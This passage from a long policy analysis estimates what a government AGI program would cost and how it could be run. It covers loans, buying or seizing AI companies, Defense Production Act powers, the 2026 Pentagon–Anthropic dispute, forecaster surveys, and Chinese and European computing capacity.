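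The memo proposes funding separate from the bank to "completely support" its Manhattan-style programs. That division seems right, because the bank could finance power and buildings while Congress paid for the research.

### Who would repay the loan?

A government laboratory can't solve its funding problem by borrowing from the Treasury, because it would need appropriations to repay the loan. A private company could borrow, but it would need income to repay the loan. Borrowing 80% of the cost of a $40 billion site at 5% interest over five years would require payments of $7.4 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford that because they bring in about $15 billion a year per gigawatt. A secret program with no customers would have no revenue, and investors would have trouble judging a project they weren't allowed to examine.

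Borrowing also creates a control problem. The government might want to stop training a model that looked dangerous, but a borrower with monthly payments to make will want to keep selling access to its model, and so will its lenders.

Credit works better for the parts of the program that other customers could use later. For 12 gigawatts, the buildings, cooling and power equipment would cost about $160 billion, and gas plants at Portsmouth's price would add $43 billion. Federal loans could cover about $160 billion, or 80%, of that total. At a 5% subsidy rate, Congress would need to appropriate $8 billion for the loans. Private owners would put in the other $40 billion and charge the program rent, which Congress would have to fund every year. This would spread the cost over a decade or more without reducing it, and the government would still need about $320 billion up front for chips and networking.

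## Would it be cheaper to buy or take over an existing AI company?

Buying OpenAI or Anthropic would give a government a working research team almost at once, but at several times the cost of building the same computing capacity. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) puts the company's fully diluted valuation near $1.5 trillion, a figure that includes shares promised to employees and others, whom a buyer would also have to pay. OpenAI, which is still private, raised $11 billion the same month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

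### The price of a whole company

Buyers of public companies usually pay 20% to 40% more than the market price, because shareholders who are happy with their shares won't otherwise sell. The table uses a premium of 30%.

| Company | Latest valuation ($ billion) | With a 30% premium ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,500 | 1,950 |
| OpenAI | 1,250 | 1,600 |
| Alphabet | About 3,400 | About 4,400 |

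(Alphabet's value follows from the roughly $500 billion, or almost 13%, that it lost in a day after its October results.)

Nobody can price Google DeepMind separately from the rest of Google. It has no shares of its own, it uses Google's chips and data centers, and its models run inside search, advertising and cloud services that Google sells as a whole. A government that wanted it would have to buy all of Alphabet or negotiate a separation without a market price to start from.

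Belfield judged in 2024 that nationalizing at market price would cost trillions. He presumably had the largest technology companies in mind, since investors valued OpenAI at only about $157 billion that autumn. Buying just the two leading independent developers would now cost about $3.6 trillion.

These prices also change quickly. Investors had expected Anthropic to be worth about $2 trillion before enthusiasm for AI shares cooled in the autumn. ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) values the company at nearly $2.2 trillion on December 3, two weeks after its debut. Published share prices for that week conflict, so the offering price is a safer basis for an estimate. If the $2.2 trillion figure is right, the company's value rose in those two weeks by more than the cost of 12 gigawatts of data centers.

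Buying Anthropic at $1.95 trillion would cost about eight times as much as the 5.5 gigawatts of capacity that a company of its size uses. Borrowing the money at 4% would cost the government $78 billion a year in interest, more than the $70 billion a year it would cost to run a program at Anthropic's current scale.

### What the buyer would inherit

A buyer would get some of the purchase price back in the form of the company's cash. Anthropic raised $119.5 billion before expenses from its public offering and a private share sale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), though it already owes more than half of that for the coming year's computing.

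The buyer would also take on the computing contracts, which total as much as $900.9 billion for Anthropic and about $730 billion for OpenAI. Adding these to the purchase price would be wrong, because investors already account for them when they value the shares, and the program would need much of that computing anyway. But investors also assume that customers will help pay for the computing. If the government closed Anthropic to the public and ran it as a secret laboratory, it would lose that revenue and still owe the cloud companies at least $276 billion. Both companies rent most of their computing, so the government would own few of the chips even if it bought the whole company.

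Buying half the shares would be cheaper but might not give the buyer control. Anthropic set up a trust with no financial stake in the company to choose most of its directors, and OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. A purchase agreement would have to change these arrangements.

The staff are the hardest part of an AI company to buy, because the law can't make them stay. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and the board reinstated him. A government purchase could set off a similar revolt, and it would also make many employees rich enough to stop working.

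Higher pay could persuade some of them to stay. Paying a thousand key researchers $10 million each would cost $10 billion a year, which is small next to a $450 billion takeover premium. The government would have to pay them through a contractor or a special corporation, because ordinary federal salaries are capped at around $200,000. Higher pay wouldn't help retain people who object to working for the military, or foreign researchers who couldn't get security clearances.

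### Taking a company without its consent

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Courts normally set this at fair market value on the day of the taking, excluding any increase caused by the government's own need for the property. A forced purchase might therefore avoid the takeover premium, but the government would still have to pay for more than computers and office furniture. After the Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, the Supreme Court ruled in *Kimball Laundry* (1949) that the owners were owed compensation for their customer routes as well as for the building and machines.

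The president also needs legal authority to take the company. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him, 6–3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because neither the Constitution nor any law gave him that power. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion, which later courts have relied on heavily, that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it.

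A president who seized an AI company by executive order would probably lose for the same reason. Congress has let most wartime seizure laws lapse, along with the requisition power in the Defense Production Act. A 1948 military draft law still allows the president to take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, but only orders for articles and materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program. A general-purpose AI model doesn't fit that description well.

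However, a court defeat might come too late to matter. Truman held the steel mills for about eight weeks and then gave them back. A government that held an AI company for eight weeks could copy its models in the first few hours. A court could order officials to delete the copies, but it would have trouble checking that they had.

### Could the Defense Production Act compel a company to train a model?

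The act's priority ratings, which put government orders ahead of others, apply most clearly to things a company already sells. If the Pentagon placed a rated order for ordinary access to Anthropic's model Claude, the company would probably have to fill that order before its other customers' orders.

It is less certain that the government could enforce an order for Claude without its usual restrictions. A supplier can refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could argue that its limits on use are among those terms. The government would answer that a company can't use its terms to veto lawful military work. An order to train a new model would be even harder to enforce, because a supplier can also refuse to provide something it doesn't normally sell. Anthropic sells access to finished models and doesn't normally train models to order and hand over the files. It might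 also claim that being forced to build a model with different values would violate its freedom of speech.

Even a valid order would not bind the researchers, because the act's priority power doesn't cover employment contracts. General Motors' ventilators are the best-known recent case of a company making something new under the act, but the company was already preparing to build them, so they are a weak precedent for compulsion. If the government used the act to reserve most computing capacity for its own project, researchers would have few other places to do this work, but they still wouldn't have to do it for the government.

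### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The closest test came in 2026 and involved an existing model. Anthropic had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. Anthropic's terms for national security customers prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the sequence of events from the court's opinion.

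| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts |
| February 24 | He gives Anthropic until February 27 to accept such a term |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| March 3 | Hegseth finds that Claude presents a significant supply chain risk |
| March 6 | The Pentagon orders Anthropic's products removed within 180 days |
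| September 25 | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the exclusion, 2–1 |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that the Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to remove the restrictions. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. The Pentagon chose to exclude Anthropic, so no court has decided whether the act can force a company to supply a model on the government's terms.

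The legal fight over the exclusion continues. The Pentagon had relied on two legal designations, and in August a federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The September ruling upheld the other, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchases. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed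 rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Exclusion turned out to be a weak threat against a company with so many other customers. The $200 million contract was worth less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, and investors still bought its shares in November. The Pentagon had an alternative, though, because OpenAI agreed within about a day of the February deadline to supply its classified networks. A government with several capable suppliers can usually replace one that refuses, but it would have much less bargaining power if a single company were clearly ahead.

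### What control has cost before

| Case | What the government controlled | Result for taxpayers, in dollars of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1917–1920 | Nearly all the main lines | Cost about $1.1 billion |
| Conrail, 1976–1987 | A new company built from bankrupt railroads | Put in over $7 billion, got back about $1.9 billion |
| AIG, 2008–2012 | At first 79.9% of the insurer | Committed up to $182 billion, gained about $23 billion |
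| General Motors, 2009–2013 | About 61% of the carmaker | Put in about $50 billion, lost about $11 billion |

During the First World War, the government in effect rented the railroads, paying their owners the average operating income of the three years before the takeover. The same formula wouldn't work for an AI company. Anthropic has reported a large loss for 2026 so far, so the formula would pay its owners nothing, and they would certainly sue. If a court instead awarded them a 5% yearly return on $1.5 trillion, the rent would be $75 billion a year.

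The later cases were cheaper relative to the size of the businesses because the companies had failed or were about to. Even so, disputes over price could last for years. More than four years after taking the lines of Penn Central, the largest of the bankrupt railroads whose lines formed Conrail, the government settled with the company for about $2.1 billion. A large AIG shareholder also sued the government. In 2015 a judge ruled that the government had acted unlawfully in demanding AIG shares in return for its loan, but awarded no damages because the shares would have been worthless without the rescue. An appeals court later threw out the claim on other grounds.

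A collapse in AI valuations could therefore make a takeover affordable. At a fifth of its offering price, Anthropic would cost $300 billion, not much more than the cost of 5.5 gigawatts of new data centers. In a bankruptcy, the buyer could also leave unwanted contracts behind, as General Motors' rescuers did, though the cloud companies would lose income they were counting on. The buyer would still have to persuade the staff to stay after their shares had lost most of their value.

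### Four routes compared

Compulsion takes two rows in the table because an order and a seizure have very different prices.

| Route | Approximate price | Time to get a team working | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build from scratch | $220–260 billion for 5.5 gigawatts | Two years or more | Protests from losing bidders |
| Contract with a company | $70 billion a year at Anthropic's scale, plus profit | A few months | The company may refuse the terms |
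| Buy a company | $1.6–2 trillion, plus later computing bills | Around a year | Owners must agree and Congress must pay |
| Compel by rated order | A normal contract price | Weeks, or far longer if the company sues | Nobody has tested it for training a model |
| Seize a company | $1.25–1.5 trillion | Days to take over, years to settle the price | Unlawful without an act of Congress |

(The times are rough estimates. For the last two routes, they assume that the staff stay.)

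Contracting is the best of these options for a government in a hurry, because it uses an existing team and costs less per year than the interest on a purchase. A contract could also give officials the right to start and stop training and to receive the finished model, which is most of what they would want from ownership. But a company worth more than a trillion dollars doesn't need the work, and it might refuse to hand over a model that could replace its own products. If the government bought a company instead, it could keep the business running and sell the shares later, as it did with AIG. That might recover much of the money, but taxpayers would bear the loss if the share price fell.

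### What forecasters expected in 2025

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy how likely the US government was to lead a project to build advanced AI. Its report, *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, defines the target as a system that makes leading teams' research on algorithms ten times faster. Assuming that someone in the United States would build such a system by the end of 2035, participants put the chance that a government-led project would build and acquire the first one at 34% on average, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%.

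| Form of project | Chance | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of laboratories | 14% | Avoids picking a winner | Rival companies may work together badly |
| Single contractor | 9% | Companies already want to build it | Congress would have to fund it |
| Government laboratory | 4% | Could hire staff if private research were banned | Far behind in computing and talent |
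| Nationalization partway through | 4% | A sudden disaster might demand fast action | Staff might resign in protest |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | An adversary's breakthrough might prompt it | Staff might move to a rival, even abroad |

Funding was a reason for both higher and lower estimates. One participant doubted that the government would spend enough to compete with frontier companies, and another thought budget limits would hold back a government laboratory in particular. A consortium seemed easier because it might need coordination rather than federal money. But IAPS concluded that a major security shock could raise public spending above what the companies spend, and that the Pentagon's large budget could plausibly support a project.

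The consortium argument means that the 34% is too high for a publicly funded program, because IAPS required the government to control training and acquire the model, but not to pay. The 4% for nationalization understates the chance of a takeover, because it covers only projects that move from a private laboratory to a government one before they are finished. Two participants thought the government was more likely to nationalize a company after seeing an impressive finished model.

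The forecasts deserve only modest weight. The workshop lasted three hours, and discussion barely changed anyone's mind. Participants also saw data on 35 earlier American technologies, none of which involved nationalization. The government-led share ranged from 23% for past AI developments to 78% for megaprojects. Weighting all five categories equally, the organizers' statistical tool gave 59%, well above the participants' own average.

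### The case for and against nationalization in 2026

The Pentagon dispute made nationalization a more practical question. Alex Karp, chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, warned in March that AI companies would provoke their own nationalization if they eliminated white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military. Altman wrote during the dispute that it might be better for a government to build AGI, although he thought this unlikely on the current path.

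Supporters argue that a country shouldn't let a private board decide what its armed forces can do with a decisive technology. They also worry about theft. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study that found companies may be unable to protect their models from determined foreign governments without official help. Public ownership would also give taxpayers a share if AGI makes its owners enormously rich.

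Opponents can use the same dispute to argue that government ownership would remove a useful check. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, and a nationalized laboratory would have no independent board to refuse. Some IAPS participants also thought nationalization would stifle innovation or that the public and the industry would oppose it. Anthropic's stock market listing probably strengthens that opposition, since ordinary savers and pension funds can now own its shares.

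The government can also influence these companies without buying them. It can help protect their data centers, and in June it used export licensing to make Anthropic switch off its two most advanced models. These powers work fairly well against theft and dangerous releases, but they don't let the government order a training run that a company doesn't want to do. The case for a takeover is therefore strongest if one company gets far ahead and refuses to work for the state on any terms, though that company would probably also be the most expensive to buy.

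## Could China pay for and equip such a program?

China's leaders could take over an AI company with far less legal trouble than an American president would have. A 2010 law on defense mobilization lets the state requisition civilian property in an emergency, and a court would be very unlikely to stop it. The state could probably also fund the program. Its main problem would be getting enough chips, because China makes too few of them and the United States restricts what it can buy.

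### The budget

China's GDP is about 145 trillion yuan, so a program that took the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, 0.4%, would cost 580 billion yuan a year. That is about $87 billion at 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the exchange rate implied by Alibaba's latest results as reported in Yicai's *阿里最新财报* (2026). At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in China, it is about $170 billion. The purchasing power figure is a better guide to what China could spend on buildings, power plants and wages, but the exchange-rate figure is better for chips, because foreign chips are priced in dollars and Chinese chip factories depend on imported machines.

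The program would take about 2% of China's combined central and local public spending. It would cost more than the central government's science and technology budget, which was about 400 billion yuan in 2025, so Beijing would probably borrow. It could do so, since it planned to sell 1.3 trillion yuan of special long-term bonds in 2025. The national legislature has never rejected a government budget.

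Local governments have much less to spare. Their income from land sales fell from 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024. Late that year, Beijing approved a 10 trillion yuan plan to refinance debts that local governments had kept off their books. They could offer a program land and cheap electricity, but not much cash.

| Source | Announced (billion yuan) | At market rates ($ billion) | At purchasing power ($ billion) | Spent or paid in |
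|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third national chip fund, 2024 | 344 | 51 | 100 | Partly; some owners have ten years to pay |
| National AI fund, 2025 | 60 | 9 | 18 | Unclear |
| National venture capital fund, 2025 | 1,000 over 20 years | 149 | 290 | 100 billion yuan promised by the central government |
| Bank of China's AI finance plan, 2025 | 1,000 over 5 years | 149 | 290 | Unclear |
| Alibaba | 380 over 3 years | 57 | 110 | 244 billion yuan ($36 billion) in 18 months |
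| Tencent | No total | – | – | 166 billion yuan ($25 billion) in nine months |
| ByteDance, 2026 | Up to 470 | 70 | 140 | Unclear |

(The Alibaba and ByteDance plans come from Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*, which relays figures from the rating agency Moody's. Alibaba's spending adds its latest quarter to those in KrASIA's *Alibaba's cloud growth comes with a rising AI bill*.)

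The state funds would provide less money for such a program than their announced sizes suggest. The chip fund is one of the AI fund's investors, so adding the two counts some money twice. Most of the trillion yuan of venture capital is money officials hope other investors will contribute, and borrowers would have to repay the bank's loans. The chip fund invests in factories and suppliers and doesn't buy finished chips for training runs.

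Companies are spending faster. If Alibaba and Tencent spend as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third, and ByteDance carries out its plan, the three will spend about $136 billion this year. That is 0.6% of China's GDP, but less than a fifth of what the four American hyperscalers plan to spend. Some of the $136 billion has little to do with AI, since Tencent's total includes land, offices and intellectual property, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元* (2026).

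The spending is also straining the companies' finances. Tencent's third-quarter capital spending was more than six times that of a year earlier, and its free cash flow was negative 69 billion yuan, partly because it paid for computing in advance (李 [Li], *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？*, 2026). Alibaba had a deficit of 34 billion yuan. In May its chief executive, Eddie Wu, expected to spend "far, far" more than the original target (Bloomberg, *Alibaba, Tencent Investors Look Past Slow Growth to AI Potential*, 2026). By November he was saying that Alibaba might cut its long-term plans because of changes in computing policy around the world (饶 [Rao], *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, 2026).

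### Chips made in China

Huawei designs the Ascend series, China's leading AI chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes most of the processors. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The longer version of the study, written for Epoch AI, puts Huawei's output at 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's at 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s.

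Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of an H100. Epoch AI assumes the better version costs around $20,000, or about $40,000 per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's B300 also costs about $40,000 but has the computing power of two and a half H100s, so at these prices China pays about two and a half times as much for the same computation.

Even so, with a budget of 0.4% of GDP, the program could buy and house all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 for less than two-thirds of one year's budget. At $20,000 each, the chips would cost $30 billion. They would need a little under two gigawatts of data centers, which would add about $26 billion at American prices for buildings, cooling and power supply. The program could not spend the rest of the budget on more Huawei chips that year, because it would already have bought them all.

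SMIC can't get the most advanced lithography machines because of American export controls. Its best process fits only half as many transistors into a square millimeter as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips. But the number of wafers isn't what holds Huawei back. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a conservative estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity is 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Each Ascend 950 contains two pieces of silicon of about 400 square millimeters, and a wafer has room for about 140 of them. Suppose only 30% of them work. Then

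140 × 0.3 / 2 = 21 chips per wafer,

and the 1.07 million Ascend 950s due this year would take about 51,000 wafers, less than one month of SMIC's advanced capacity.

High-bandwidth memory is the bottleneck. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before the United States banned sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out this year.

| Chip | Made in 2026 | Source of memory |
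|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's likely output. If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese makers supplied, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it could make about 11 million. Even an optimistic estimate for 2030 is 12 to 18 million.

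The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That claim looks too strong. By Epoch AI's figures, a thirteenfold increase would reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output, though Huawei has no way of getting enough memory even for that.

Weaker chips can still make a strong computer if enough of them work together. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384 Ascend chips, about five times as many as Nvidia puts in a rack. Each Ascend has a third of the performance of an Nvidia chip, but the larger number more than makes up for this, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Huawei's next system should link 8,192 chips, but data will have to pass through several layers of switches, and Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how much this slows training.

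Software has been a problem too. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Meituan, a delivery company, has since claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If the claim is true, training at that scale is now possible on Chinese chips, though the cluster would still be a small fraction of the size of the largest American ones.

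Running a finished model is easier than training one. Huawei designed the Ascend 950PR, which makes up half of this year's output, for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. Epoch AI notes that slower memory does less harm at that stage. A state program could use Huawei's chips to serve users and keep the country's Nvidia chips for training.

### Nvidia chips, bought, smuggled and rented

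After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, which has the same computing power as the H100 but more memory. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found that deliveries were still negligible in July 2026. ByteDance and Tencent received their first chips in August. Each could reportedly buy up to 100,000, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* notes that most were supposed to go to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

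Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them without saying why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips. The Council on Foreign Relations had warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

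Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, but thought the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this rented capacity at a million H100-equivalents in 2026, with 2.8 million expected by the end of 2027.

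That forecast came out weeks before a new American rule took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" across one data center or several linked ones. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is only about 760 H100s. Data centers already above it have until mid-February 2027 to get a license or risk losing access to future exports. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

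### Horinger, and how much one project could gather

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's power by counting cooling units in satellite images, and inferred from Huawei's sales which chips it probably contains. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

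Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the cost of Huawei's Horinger site at $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts of computing equipment. This is $38 billion per gigawatt, the same as Epoch AI's general price for an American-style site, so the figure probably isn't independent evidence of what Huawei paid. Epoch AI expects the site to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

A single project would therefore have to pool chips from many places. The table gives a rough estimate of what China could use at the end of 2026.

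| Source | Million H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips | 1.5 | Epoch AI's sales and production estimates |
| Other Chinese chips | 0.3–0.7 | Guess |
| Nvidia chips in mainland China | 0.5–1.0 | Guess from past sales and smuggling |
| Total in mainland China | 2.3–3.2 | |
| Rented abroad | 1.0 | *South China Morning Post* |

The state couldn't count on the rented chips, since their owners could cut it off. It would also have to leave companies enough chips to run their services. If it took half of what is on the mainland, the project would have about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, somewhat less than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. That equals about 17 sites the size of Horinger. If these chips reached 30% of their peak speed, a hundred-day run would deliver

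1.4 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP,

slightly more than one gigawatt of OpenAI's 2025 chips could do in the same time. The largest training run in late 2027 will probably use nearly twice as many H100-equivalents, and an American state program could order several times more. (ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that the US government has no reliable way of knowing how China uses its computing, so the estimate could easily be off by half.)

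### Spare electricity and empty data centers

China could easily power the program. At Horinger's efficiency, the pooled chips would need about 3 gigawatts, and China added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024. Most of that was wind and solar, which can't run a data center alone, but the country's coal plants operate only about half the time and could supply the rest. A gigawatt at Horinger's efficiency supports about 480,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what it would support with Rubin chips, but China has enough spare electricity to run at that lower efficiency.

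China also has builders with spare capacity. Total investment in the country fell in the first seven months of 2026 even as investment in AI infrastructure rose, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies. Satellite images of Horinger show that data centers have replaced whole villages. But one zone of the campus has so little cooling equipment that its buildings probably don't contain powerful AI chips.

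The state has already tried directing investment into computing. Its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" program encourages companies to build data centers in western provinces with cheap power. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 633 large data centers and 60 AI computing centers by 2023, a year after the program began. Many newer data centers then stood idle. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025 that developers had announced more than 500 AI data center projects in two years, and cited Chinese media reports that as much as 80% of the new computing capacity was unused. In July 2025, Reuters reported that officials were planning a national network to sell the surplus.

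Local officials had an incentive to approve data center projects that would count as growth, whether or not anyone wanted the computing. Many of the sites were too small for training large models, too far from users for quick responses, or equipped with chips that developers didn't want. A central AGI program would have a single demanding customer, which should prevent the worst of these mistakes, but the idle sites would add little to its capacity. They are also a reason to treat official totals of Chinese computing power with caution.

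### Is Beijing trying to build AGI?

People who think so point to official statements and leading companies' ambitions. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of general AI. Xi has since called for a nationwide effort to master AI's core technologies. Eddie Wu and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, both say they are working toward AGI, and the state could order them to work together. The US-China Commission had this sort of competition in mind when it asked Congress for a Manhattan Project-style program.

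The other view is that Beijing mostly wants AI in factories, offices and public services. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets, such as AI agents and devices reaching 70% of the population or market by 2027. The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* describes AGI as a rare ambition among Chinese companies. State money goes to hundreds of local projects and to chipmaking, with no sign of a single large training cluster. The closest known Chinese counterpart to the Manhattan Project is an effort, described by Reuters in December 2025, to build advanced lithography machines.

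The second view fits the evidence better. The strongest reason is that when Washington offered Nvidia's H200s, Chinese officials held up imports for months to protect demand for domestic chips. A government racing to build AGI would probably have taken every chip it could get. Supporters of the first view can answer that Beijing is preparing for a longer race and doesn't want to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off, as Nvidia's halt in November showed.

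A secret central project is possible, but it couldn't be very large. Gathering 1.4 million H100-equivalents would take about half the AI chips in China, and Alibaba and Tencent would have to explain to their shareholders and cloud customers where the computing power had gone.

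## What do European and British supercomputer programs show?

The European Union and Britain publish what they spend on AI computing, so their programs are better evidence than China's of how much governments will pay. Both buy computing for researchers and companies to share, and neither is trying to build AGI. Their most powerful finished machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 2% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

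### JUPITER and the AI factories

The EU buys supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which it runs with participating countries. JUPITER, at Jülich in western Germany, cost €500 million, including six years of operation. The EU paid half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each.

EuroHPC JU chose Jülich in June 2022 to host the supercomputer JUPITER and initially planned to start installation in 2023. It did not sign the supply contract until October 2023, and JUPITER opened in September 2025. The project kept to its budget, but JUPITER passed 10¹⁸ high-precision operations a second about three and a half years after the American machine Frontier. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) for Europe's next AI sites puts JUPITER at about 24,000 H100-equivalents. If it did nothing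 else for a hundred days, JUPITER could train a model with about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly less than the 10²⁶ at which President Biden's executive order required companies to report training runs.

JUPITER is one of 12 supercomputers that EuroHPC JU has bought, according to its *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The agency also oversees 19 "AI factories", supercomputing centers that give startups and small companies computing time and free technical help. The EU pays up to half the cost of a new AI machine, and the host countries pay the rest. The supercomputers and AI factories should cost the EU and national governments a combined €10 billion or so from 2021 to 2027.

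### Who would pay for the gigafactories

The planned "gigafactories" are much larger. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists four sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000. The headline cost is €30 billion, which DW (2026) converts to $34 billion, but very little of that is committed public money.

| Source | € billion | Status |
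|---|---|---|
| EU, current budget | 1 | Committed |
| National governments, to match it | At least 1 | Countries are still making commitments |
| EU, budget from 2028 | 4 | Not yet adopted |
| National governments, to match it | At least 4 | Depends on the EU's share |
| Private investors | 20 | Hoped for |

Public money won't directly pay for building the EU's AI gigafactories. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the law allowed the EU to contribute to building costs, but under the tender it promises to buy computing time once a site is running. The EU can commit at most 17% of the cost of the site's computing equipment, and national governments must commit at least as much. Private owners must raise the money first, and they decide what to do with the capacity that governments don't buy. The gigafactories therefore don't meet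 the definition of a state AGI program, even though the public sector would be a large customer.

The tender counts chips in H100-equivalents, so its minimum size is surprisingly small. With Nvidia's Rubin chips, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 53 megawatts and cost about $2.1 billion. The European Commission expects a site to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly estimate $3 billion to $5 billion for 100,000 processors, with a power supply of 130 to 180 megawatts. Both estimates are probably for 100,000 physical chips, which would have far more computing power than the tender requires.

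At their minimum size, the seven sites together would have 600,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what the largest single training run is likely to use in late 2027. If private investors put in as much as the Commission hopes and all €30 billion went to building the sites, they could have about 1.6 million, slightly fewer than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

### About two years from plan to bids

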